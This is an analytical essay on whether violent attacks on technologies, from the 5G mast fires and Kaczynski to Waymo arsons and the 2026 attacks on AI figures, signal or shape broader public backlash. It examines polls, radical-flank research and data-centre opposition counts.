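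Jolley and Paterson were mainly interested in anger, which they thought might explain why the theory led to support for violence. Anger explained only about 0.01 of the 0.44 link. The survey measured everything at once, so it cannot show whether the theory made people favour violence or whether people who already favoured violence found the theory attractive. The respondents came from an online panel, nearly three-quarters were women, and their average age was 34, so the survey's averages may not hold for the whole country.

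Jolley and Paterson's hypotheses concerned violence, so they put two questions about signing petitions and joining boycotts in the supplement. Those questions are more useful for forecasting politics, because even a perfect measure of sympathy for arson would not show how many people would take lawful action over 5G.

Estimates of how many people believed that 5G was causing Covid-19 varied widely with the wording of the question. Langguth and colleagues compare two polls from spring 2020. In a British poll, more than 20 per cent agreed at least a little with the theory, but respondents had four ways to agree and one to disagree. A Norwegian poll with balanced answers found 2.4 per cent. Someone who took the British figure at face value in May 2020 and considered it alongside the number of burned masts could have wrongly concluded that a fifth of the country was close to revolt.

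### What happened to 5G

British 5G networks kept growing, from about 3,000 sites in September 2020, ten times as many as a year earlier, to 29,166 by July 2025, according to Ofcom. Both figures count each operator's equipment separately, so the number of physical masts is lower. Attacks became rarer after July 2020, but Langguth and colleagues list later ones in Britain, Canada and South Africa.

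Lawful opponents of 5G had their main successes before the fires. In 2019 the environment minister of the Brussels region halted a 5G trial because of the region's radiation limits, and the town council of Glastonbury, in Somerset, opposed the rollout. Brussels later relaxed its limits. Glastonbury's vote had little practical effect, because English planning policy does not let councils refuse a mast on health grounds if it meets international guidelines on radiation exposure. No large British party took up the cause afterwards.

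The British government did restrict 5G in July 2020, the summer of the fires, when it banned operators from buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It acted because of security concerns and American sanctions, not health fears. A loosely worded forecast of "government action against 5G within a year" would therefore have come true, but for reasons other than the arsonists'.

Some of the people who feared 5G did join a mass movement, but it was against lockdowns and vaccines. In the Norwegian poll, people who thought that 5G affected the spread of Covid-19 also tended to think that someone was exaggerating the disease to get everyone vaccinated (a correlation of 0.41). I doubt that the fires added much as an early sign of the protests of 2020 and 2021, since the lockdowns themselves were a far better reason to expect them. But the case is a fair warning that attacks on a technology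 can come before a backlash against something else.

### Computers: CLODO and Kaczynski

In April 1980 a group calling itself CLODO, initials that stood for a committee to liquidate or hijack computers, wrecked equipment and records at the Toulouse offices of Philips, the Dutch electronics company. It attacked the computer maker CII-Honeywell-Bull a few days later. Over the next three years the group attacked other offices, mostly around Toulouse, including the computer centre of the local prefecture in January 1983. The attacks then stopped, and police never identified anyone responsible. Members of the group told a French magazine that they worked in computing and objected to the use of computers to keep files on people and control them.

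The wider backlash over computer files in France came before CLODO's first attack in 1980. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link official records on every French citizen through a single number. The backlash, led by journalists, lawyers and members of parliament, resulted in a January 1978 law that restricted such files and created a regulator to enforce it. This timing fits the late-symptom view. But the sociologists who developed that view were describing the remains of mass protest, and CLODO was not a remnant of one, because there had been no mass protest over SAFARI.

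No further backlash followed. The French state gave households free Minitels during the 1980s, small terminals for looking up phone numbers and buying train tickets. About five million were in use by the end of the decade.

Kaczynski's first bomb, in 1978, would have been even harder to use as a forecast, because nobody knew his motive. He sent or planted bombs at universities, airlines and other targets, and the FBI named the case after the first two. His motive became public only in 1995, when *The Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word essay against industrial society after he promised to stop if a newspaper did so. For most of those 17 years an analyst could not have known to class the attacks as opposition to technology, let alone estimated how often such attacks precede a wider backlash. Meanwhile the share of American households with a computer rose from 8 per cent in 1984 to 51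 per cent in 2000.

CLODO and Kaczynski failed to attract a movement partly because they had to hide. Their sympathisers had no public group to join, whereas people who admired the French crop-pullers could join them by signing a charter. Their demands were also hard to meet. Officials could regulate databases, as France had just done, but they could not end industrial society. Many people also chose to buy computers. Office workers who feared for their jobs had unions that could bargain over the new machines, so they had little reason to support a bomber.

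### Kaczynski's later readers

Kaczynski eventually found followers. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* dates his influence among insurrectionary anarchists, the wing of anarchism that favours illegal direct action, to the early 2010s. He wrote that people had been willing to spend much time on research for him only since 2011. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway that year, copied parts of Kaczynski's essay into his own manifesto. Books and online publications inspired by Kaczynski have since gathered hundreds of thousands of followers, and some people who recently attacked AI targets admire him. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorism inspired by him. According to Lubrano, the man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

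This can reasonably be called a delayed effect of the bombing. *The Washington Post* would not have printed a long essay by an unknown former mathematician if he had not killed people, and few people would be reading it now without its notoriety. If the outcome in question is further violence, the campaign of 1978 to 1995 did help to cause some, decades later.

Kaczynski's effect on politics is much weaker. His readers do not share a demand or form a movement. They include anarchists, environmental extremists and neo-Nazis, whose white supremacism he rejected before his death in 2023. Following an account takes little effort, and many people who share jokes about "Uncle Ted" presumably do not want to take part in a revolution. His ideas have not decided any election or law. His readership may also be a symptom of more recent discontents, such as unease about smartphones and social media,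 that people found words for in an old and famous text.

The delay was also too long for a useful forecast, since thirty-three years passed between the first bomb and the year Kaczynski noticed willing helpers. Nor could anyone have known in 1980 that people today would still read Kaczynski but have forgotten CLODO.

### Attacks on driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested its cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, before opening a taxi service there. By the end of 2018 police had recorded at least 21 incidents in about two years, in which people slashed tyres, threw rocks or tried to force the cars off the road. Police said one man pointed a revolver at the employee behind the wheel. The man reportedly told officers he despised the cars, and mentioned a woman whom a self-driving Uber had killed in nearby Tempe that March. Police warned another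 resident about driving at the cars, and he said one had nearly hit his son.

The attackers were targeting the technology and gave their reasons, and the residents arrived at similar reasons without being organised. Waymo still opened a driverless service to the public in Chandler in October 2020 and later spread across much of the Phoenix area. A forecaster who treated the attacks as an early warning might have expected Chandler or Arizona to restrict the cars.

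The best-known fires were less clearly protests against driverless cars. On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo, and someone set it alight with a firework. The crowd made no demands. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned at least five Waymos. Some protesters distrusted the cars because police can request footage from their cameras, so the choice of target was probably not pure chance, but the crowds had gathered over immigration.

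One way to judge such cases is to ask what else the crowd destroyed and whether anyone had complained about the object beforehand. When the Los Angeles Dodgers won the World Series in October 2024, a crowd burned a city bus, but this was not generally seen as a protest against buses. A robotaxi is an even easier target because it has no driver to object and belongs to a rich company. Some people in the Chinatown crowd may well have hated the robotaxi, but it would probably have been burned in much the same way if most of them had been indifferent to it.

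Incidents in 2026 show how much a simple count can mix together:

- On 4 July an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire after driving through a lit firework, as Maxwell (2026), in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, reported. This was an accident.
- A week later Los Angeles police arrested a man for allegedly attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). His reasons are unknown.
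- In Denver, police believe that one man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service opened in September, as Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, recounts. They are not sure that they can charge him with a crime.

The Denver case would add 30 to a tally of hostile acts and one to a tally of hostile people.

A rising count of attacks can also be misleading because there are far more cars to attack. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about four million a week, according to Stumpf. If people always attacked them once every million miles, there would now be about 200 attacks a year, and the number would grow with the fleet even if nobody became angrier. Attacks per mile would therefore be a better measure for forecasting, but no public figures exist.

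### The politics of driverless cars

Waymo has grown quickly in the cities where people burned its cars. Three weeks after the Chinatown fire, California's Public Utilities Commission let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and about 250,000 by April 2025. After the fires in Los Angeles, it suspended service in the affected area and then resumed. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because of a risk that they would drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

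Officials have mostly reacted to what the cars did on the road. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. In the autumn of 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco, and a member of the city's governing board called for a state law that would let counties vote on driverless cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state in July 2026 about Waymos that had worsened traffic on Independence Day. The article also describes vandals attacking a car with a frightened passenger inside, but the mayor's complaint was about the traffic.

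Unions have put on steadier pressure, with mixed results. The Teamsters, who represent many American lorry drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human in heavy driverless lorries, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In Boston in 2025 the union backed a proposal to require a human operator in driverless cars. The drivers' union in New York did better, as the state withdrew its plan and the city's permit expired.

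The attacks have mostly happened in Arizona and California, where state agencies decide who may operate, while the strongest political resistance has come from New York and Boston. This may be because people turn to violence where lawful channels are closed, but it is at least as likely that the attacks happen where they do because that is where the cars are. The cars are on the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco because opponents there had already lost or had never organised. In New York, the drivers acted before a fleet was operating.

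## What violence does to public support

Since April 2026, critics of AI have had to answer for other people's violence, which the drivers' union in New York never had to do. The effect on the critics' standing matters to a forecaster because an attack can change the odds of a backlash as well as give some indication of them. Voters disgusted by a firebomb might turn away from everyone who criticises AI, which would shrink the backlash that some people thought the attack had started. Or the attack might draw attention to complaints about AI and make peaceful critics look reasonable by comparison.

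Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extremists on support for its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive when the moderates gain support and negative when they lose it. Herbert Haines, who gave the idea its standard form in the 1980s, traced donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside money for the moderate groups grew as militant ones became prominent, and he concluded that the militants had made the moderates more attractive to white donors. The cause was also becoming better known in those years, so some of the money might have come anyway.

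An extreme act can change what people think of those who did it, of the moderates who share their cause, and of the demand itself. One of these opinions can change without the others, and much of the apparent disagreement among researchers comes from measuring different ones.

### Lost support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments that showed people protests in which the protesters' behaviour was more or less extreme. For three of the experiments, the researchers preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting data. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, puts the total number of participants at 3,399. The movements included animal rights campaigners, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion. An action counted as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway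 counted as well as vandalism.

In experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants supported a movement less when its members took extreme action. In five of the six experiments, they also became less favourable to its central cause. Participants' own politics made little difference. The researchers examined why support fell in the last three experiments. People judged the extreme action immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the protesters, stopped identifying with them and supported them less.

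Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life most people never hear about a quiet march. A radical action may persuade a smaller share of the people who see it and still win more support overall, because far more people see it. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over 1%. The march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000.

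The objection holds only if the blockade wins people over. If it puts off one viewer in a hundred, the movement loses 10,000 supporters because of the larger audience. Publicity therefore multiplies an attack's effect on support, whether that effect is positive or negative. The firebombing of Altman's home was world news within hours, and it seems unlikely that the coverage made the average reader more sympathetic to the attacker's cause.

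Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found a loss of support outside the laboratory in *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019). They studied 15-M, the movement whose supporters had occupied Spanish squares in 2011 to protest against austerity and corruption. In May 2016 police evicted squatters from a former bank in Barcelona, and several nights of rioting followed. A survey happened to be under way, so they could compare people who answered just before the riots with people who answered just after. Support for 15-M was 12 percentage points lower in the second group. Core supporters hardly changed their minds, and the loss came from people with weaker ties to the movement or none.

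People who answer a survey late can differ from people who answer early, and we can't tell from the study how long the drop lasted. Still, of these studies, it comes closest to what AI critics fear, because 15-M was a largely peaceful movement that lost support over a riot most of its sympathisers had nothing to do with.

The best-known study of how protest affects votes is Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), which covers Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Nonviolent protest was especially effective when police or white mobs attacked the marchers, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, newspapers wrote about riots and politicians talked about law and order.

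Wasow used rainfall as an instrument to estimate how the violence affected votes, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil to study the Swing riots. Riots broke out in more than a hundred American cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, and fewer people riot when it rains. If places that stayed dry that month later swung further to the Republicans, the riots were probably the reason. Wasow estimates that they moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans, enough to decide that year's very close presidential election.

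The estimated range is wide, and rain is a less reliable instrument than it seems. Wet weather covers a whole region, and in 1968 politics was changing at different rates across American regions for many reasons, including the third-party campaign of the segregationist George Wallace. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Gains for the moderates

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) provides the best experimental evidence for a positive effect. It describes two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran with 2,772 participants. Two of the three also worked on *The activist's dilemma*. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. Some also read about a second group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying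 property or violence, while others read about a second group that used mild tactics.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, but not when it only had radical aims. The moderates gained support because they looked less radical beside people who destroyed things. This result is compatible with the earlier paper, which measured support for the group using radical tactics rather than for the moderates.

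Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real campaign in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. YouGov surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental organisation, rose by two or three percentage points, and the increase tended to be among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

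The gain is small, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened in a week without blocked roads. People who start paying attention to climate news may become more aware of both organisations at once. Ozden, the critic of the earlier experiments, co-wrote this study. *The activist's dilemma* does not contradict its findings, since motorists could be furious with Just Stop Oil and think better of Friends of the Earth.

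Public support can also rise after a deadly riot. In 1992 a jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, and more than 50 people died in the riot that followed. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compare local votes on school spending before the riot with votes about a month after it. They report a marked liberal shift around Los Angeles, which they attribute mainly to Black and white residents who started voting after the riot. Many of these people were still voting more than ten years later.

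The white voters in Wasow's study changed sides, while in Los Angeles people who already leaned one way became more likely to vote. The rioters were not demanding the school measures, and a single riot can't show how often this happens.

### What decides the direction

Injuries don't fully explain when public support falls. They fit some of the evidence, since nobody in Just Stop Oil set out to hurt anyone and several of the losses followed street violence. But Los Angeles was by far the deadliest event in these studies, and support for liberal policies rose there, probably because of the acquittal. Millions of people had watched the video of the beating, and many could condemn the riot and still think the rioters' grievance was just. An attack on an AI executive has no comparable provocation that most of the public has seen.

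Evidence on whether attacks on property and attacks on people affect public support differently is limited, because Feinberg and colleagues grouped vandalism with blocked roads, and Simpson and colleagues similarly grouped destruction with violence. An arson at an empty building site would presumably lose opponents of data centres less support than shots at a councillor's front door. According to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, most violent online rhetoric about data centres threatens the buildings, though local officials are often targets of abuse too. Veilleux-Lepage, whom the centre cites, expects attackers to turn towards such officials as executives improve their security. If he is right, attacks will shift towards the victims voters sympathise with most easily.

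Whether the public can tell moderates from extremists probably matters most for AI. The positive effect in the experiments depends on people seeing a contrast between the two groups, and participants could see it because the text they read described both. In Barcelona nobody gave the public such a description, and 15-M took the blame. After the firebombing, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures had accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. To the extent that the public accepted this accusation, the contrast disappeared.

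The Lowy Institute argues for distinguishing peaceful protest from extremism, since groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI express public concern and do not necessarily lead anyone to extremism. Police can blur this distinction as easily as executives can. According to Abrams, American law enforcement has begun monitoring lawful local opposition to data centres. Local campaigners may find it easier than national ones to separate themselves from violence, because their neighbours know them. In Jackson County, Oregon, a founder of the campaign against GM crops condemned the raids on sugar beet, and the campaign won its vote by two to one.

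Support before the event also matters, and it gives reason to doubt that attacks help AI's critics by publicising their cause. Attention is most valuable to an obscure movement. The mast fires of 2020 gave the theory about 5G most of its publicity because almost nobody had been writing about it, whereas newspapers wrote about AI every day before anyone threw a firebomb. AI's critics already had the attention that radical action sometimes brings, so an attack could do little for them and risked a good deal of their respectability. Their core supporters would probably stay, as 15-M's did.

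Fear of disorder can help either side, depending on who offers to end it. It drew English voters towards reform in 1831 and, on Wasow's account, white American voters away from civil rights in 1968. The Whigs of 1831 were suppressing the riots while offering a concession, whereas the Republicans of 1968 offered only order. It isn't obvious who would take either position on AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the US* (2026) lists fear of AI among the motives for violence that are not clearly left or right, so neither party can easily blame the other for an attack.

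### From crowds to a lone attacker

All of this evidence concerns groups, and most of it concerns crowds. A riot shows onlookers that hundreds of their neighbours are angry enough to take risks, which can bring sympathisers out to vote, as seems to have happened in Los Angeles. A lone attack doesn't show that, so the gains in support are the findings least likely to apply to it.

One or a few terrorists can move opinion in a whole country. Research by Amélie Godefroidt, Micha Germann and Fernando Mendez, summarised in The Loop, suggests that Islamist attacks shape political attitudes in Western democracies as much as they did two decades ago. But those attacks give a frightened public an outgroup to blame. It is much harder to turn people against those who worry about AI, because so many people do. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025), 49.2 per cent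 of Americans said they were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work. People who share that worry know from their own case that it doesn't lead to firebombs. Reports that an attacker was mentally ill should further weaken the association between worrying about AI and violence.

The 2026 polls show no sign that the April attacks did AI's critics much harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* compares a survey that ended in March with one four months later. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while views of AI in general did not change. If the attacks had lowered opposition by 12 points, as the riots lowered support for 15-M, other causes would have had to raise it by 24 points in four months, which seems too much. The overall rise could easily hide a smaller loss. The survey question also would not identify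 people who oppose a data centre but dislike those campaigning against it.

Nor does the rise show that the attacks helped, since electricity bills and new building projects are much more likely causes.

Kuran's model implies that an attack could also silence people without changing their minds. Polarization Research Lab, an academic group that has tracked American attitudes to violence since 2022, surveyed people in the week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. According to the lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025), fear of violence leads many citizens to express their political views less. The people most likely to fall silent after an attack on AI are presumably those near the targets, such as councillors, company staff and executives.

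Opponents of data centres show little sign of such silence. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a mid-May survey of 1,000 adults, 40.1 per cent said they would consider signing a petition against a data centre in their community. Another 27.9 per cent would contact an official to oppose it, 25.5 per cent would speak against it at a meeting and 20.4 per cent would attend a protest (respondents could choose several). These figures surely overstate how many people would act. About 1,000 people pledged to pull up GM plants for genetiX snowball, and very few came. But the answers suggest that five weeks after the Indianapolis shooting, people still thought ordinary opposition to a data centre was respectable enough to admit to a pollster.

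### How many people sympathise with anti-technology violence?

A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes this result as a reason for concern. Jan Zilinsky and Thomas Zeitzoff had found something similar in *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, using a scale of hostility to technology built from attitudes to social media, AI and modern life. People who scored higher were more likely to support contentious action against technology companies, a category broader than violence. In an article on their results, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff describe anti-technology sentiment as a minority view and doubt that a sweeping anti-technology platform would win many votes.

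A link is "robust" if it survives changes in the method of analysis, but it can still be small. If 4 per cent of people with little fear of technology said political violence can be justified, and 8 per cent of the most fearful said so, support would be twice as high among the most fearful, but 92 per cent of them would still reject violence.

Such a correlation also compares people with one another at one time, whereas a forecast depends on what happens when a society's fear rises. A rise in fear may not increase support for violence because, as with belief in the 5G theory, fear may not be what makes people accept it. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a survey in which anger went with support for antisocial political behaviour mainly among people who thought officials did not care about their opinions. If fear of technology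 works the same way, a responsive council could weaken the link between fear and support for violence without making anyone less afraid.

The gap between approving of violence and committing it is even larger. About half of American adults, or roughly 130 million people, fear that AI will replace workers. If ten of them carried out attacks in a year, the average chance of a person in that group doing so would be one in 13 million. Even if that fear doubled, it would be just as hard to predict who would attack, where or when.

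Polls on support for political violence can produce very different results. In 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism, surveyed 1,264 Americans, and 31 per cent said murdering Elon Musk would be at least somewhat justified, according to Gript, an Irish news site. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the same research that more than half of liberals found destroying Tesla dealerships acceptable. Yet Polarization Research Lab finds that fewer than 1 per cent of Americans endorse acts like partisan murder.

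Musk may be a special case, but the method explains much of the gap. The institute counted everyone who thought the murder justified to any degree, so a respondent could express dislike of Musk by moving one step up the scale. Fox News' *New bombshell study reveals assassination culture spreading* mentions that the respondents were not drawn at random. Gallup, the polling company, similarly warns that people answering its own general question about political violence often don't have the worst cases in mind. Far fewer approve when a question specifies assault or murder.

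Trends in support for political violence are more reliable than the level found in any one survey, because the question wording stays the same from one survey to the next. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that support was largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025 among more than 8,000 adults, despite a bitter presidential election. A preprint listed on UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page finds that support decreased in mid-2026, and Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, describes a decline across the political spectrum. So in the months after the April attacks, Americans were becoming less willing to justify violence of any kind. Individuals' views change more than the totals do. When the UC Davis researchers questioned the same people in 2022 and 2023,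 14.2 per cent had become more supportive and 19.9 per cent less.

No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly what they thought of the April attacks. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (Roytburg, 2026) found a generational divide in the online reactions, but people who comment on such news differ from the wider public and may be more accepting of violence. In the Network Contagion Research Institute's *Killing With Applause* (2024), the more social media people used, the more likely they were to call the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive at least somewhat justified.

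That killing is the best available comparison, because pollsters did ask about it. In an Emerson College poll of December 2024, 17 per cent of American voters called the killer's actions acceptable and 68 per cent called them unacceptable. Among voters under 30, 41 per cent called them acceptable and 40 per cent unacceptable. A lone gunman can evidently win the sympathy of many young people, at least when he picks an industry that many of them already hated and had dealt with personally. Altman was a less familiar target. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults less than two weeks after the firebombing and found that 28 per cent viewed him unfavourably, 18 per cent viewed him favourably and 31 per cent did not know who he was.

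## Opposition to AI and attacks on AI in order of date

Americans' opposition to new data centres near their homes grew in the months after the April attacks, but it may have been growing for years. Judging whether the attacks changed anything requires knowing what AI's opponents were already doing and how fast their numbers were rising. A few organisations have repeated the same measurement often enough to show this, one of them since 2021.

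### Public opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center asks American adults every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37 per cent were more concerned in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The figure rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Over the whole period, the share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 per cent.

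Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, and the summer of 2023. Lubrano's timeline of recent anti-technology attacks begins with an arson in November 2025, more than two years later, so those attacks could not have given early warning of the rise.

Pew's latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, about ten weeks after the firebombing of Altman's home. Its 52 per cent figure was two points higher than a year earlier. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for its sample of 3,488 people. The margin on the difference between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points, so the rise could be chance.

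Pew's question doesn't measure how much the issue matters to people. Someone who was vaguely uneasy in 2023 and now spends weekends collecting signatures against a data centre would have given the same answer both times.

The wording of a question also affects how hostile people seem. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Many people choose a middle answer if a pollster offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's survey. Only 9 per cent chose the positive answer in both the Pew and Gallup surveys. But in all five, more people were negative than positive.

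### Data centres before April 2026

Opposition has had the most political effect where a developer wants to build a data centre. The most useful series of counts comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, which tracks local opposition groups and the projects they help to block or delay. It sells detailed reports on this political risk, so it has a reason to emphasise the risk. Its headline figures also combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers about two years up to early 2025, found that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion, less than 30 per cent of the total, and delayed others worth $46 billion.

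That first report found at least 142 groups in 24 states. Their most common complaints were higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could share all of them, so the number of groups is a better measure of hostility to data centres than of hostility to AI.

Opposition to data centres grew quickly from spring 2025. Between April and June, Data Center Watch counted 20 proposals in 11 states, worth $98 billion, that were delayed or refused amid local and state opposition (Fortune, 2026). They made up two-thirds of the projects it was tracking. According to S&P Global, they were worth more than all the derailed projects it had previously identified since 2023. Andy Cvengros, who helps run the property company JLL's data-centre business, told Fortune that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts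 or put up yard signs against seven or eight of his recent deals.

By the end of 2025 there were 396 groups opposing data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* values the projects that opponents blocked or delayed that year at $152 billion in one place and at least $156 billion in another. It also says the issue influenced the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices after a campaign about power bills. Data centres were one reason for anger over bills, but it is hard to say how many votes they changed.

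The largest jump came in the first three months of 2026. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the number of opposition groups more than doubled to 833, in 49 states, and opponents collected over 235,000 petition signatures, nearly as many as in the second half of 2025. At least 75 projects, together worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria (temporary bans on building) in 14 states.

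Some of the new groups may have existed before Data Center Watch found them. But the numbers of projects in trouble, bills and signatures also rose, so most of the surge was probably real. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, support among voters also fell, from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware.

All of this happened before the shooting at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis on 6 April. The next day, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed councillors who had supported a data centre in the town. The campaign against them had begun well before the shooting, but a count of backlashes after the shooting would have to include the vote.

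### Attacks before and during April 2026

In September 2025 the risk-analysis company RANE (2025) wrote that AI infrastructure such as data centres had so far faced only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks. It thought AI would very likely inflame existing extremist ideologies and create new ones, leading to violence in the following years. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site at Meudon, near Paris, where the data-centre company Equinix was building a facility for training AI. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, alleging that the company worked with makers of AI weapons used in Gaza.

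The Vulkangruppe said it attacked the Berlin power cables in January 2026 to protect the Earth from the fossil-fuel industry and from data centres' demand for electricity. On 7 April, the day after the Indianapolis shooting, anarchists used incendiary devices to attack the building site of a university technology centre in Pisa and electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. They condemned the links between technology, research and war.

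Many of these attacks came from networks that had been sabotaging infrastructure since long before the AI boom, and AI has given some of them a new reason to attack targets they already disliked. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to the Vulkangruppe, including some on railways and power lines. That is slightly less than one a year, so a single attack in 2026 was roughly what one would have expected without the AI boom. In 2022 anarchists cut power around Grenoble to hurt two microelectronics companies, and in 2025 others cut power to a technology park in Berlin. Saboteurs also disrupted high-speed railways during the 2024 Paris Olympics and the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, and in their statements they objected to policing and crowd control.

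The total for the six months from November 2025 to April 2026 depends heavily on how an analyst treats these networks. Lubrano's article mentions seven attacks in that period:

- the arson at Meudon
- the Berlin cables
- the Italian railways
- Pisa
- the Bourges electrical facilities
- the Indianapolis shooting
- the firebombing in San Francisco

AI or data centres were clearly part of the target or the reported grievance in only four of the seven attacks, those in Meudon, Berlin, Indianapolis and San Francisco. Of these, only the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks have no known tie to an older network. An analyst could therefore count seven, four or two attacks, depending on the criteria.

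Europol's figures also show little sign that AI has steadily increased anarchist violence. Left-wing and anarchist attacks, including foiled and failed ones, made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. Because the total number of attacks also changes, these shares can't show whether the number of left-wing and anarchist attacks rose. They also leave out sabotage that national authorities did not class as terrorism.

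### What changed after April

The table sets Data Center Watch's American figures beside the attacks that Lubrano mentions in each period.

| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 188 | 20, worth $98 billion | Tesla dealerships in several European cities |
| July to December 2025 | 396 | No separate total | Berlin technology park; Meudon |
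| January to March 2026 | 833 | 75, worth $130 billion | Berlin cables; Italian railways |
| April to June 2026 | 843 | 45, worth $68 billion | Indianapolis; San Francisco; Pisa; Bourges |

A forecaster who extended the trend at the end of March would have expected the number of groups to double again, to almost 1,700 by June. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that Data Center Watch found only ten more than in March. Raising the estimate because of the two American attacks would have made it even less accurate.

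The slowdown does not show that the attacks hurt the opposition. Every state except Hawaii already had groups, so fewer places were left for new ones, and the surge of early 2026 may have included older groups that Data Center Watch had only just found. Many state legislatures also finish their work in spring, which gives campaigners less to organise around afterwards. The attacks might have scared a few people out of starting a group, but the counts are not enough to separate that effect from the others.

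Other measures kept rising. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures between April and June, over twice the national total for the previous quarter. It accounted for more than a third of the signatures Data Center Watch counted on the platform in that period, so the full total was below 1.5 million. But online petitions are easy to sign, and a widely shared one can collect signatures from people who live far from the site.

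Comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 avoids seasonal effects. The number of projects that opponents blocked or delayed rose from 20 to 45, but their total value fell by nearly a third. Their average value fell from about $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion. Either opponents had begun to fight smaller projects, or Data Center Watch had begun to include them.

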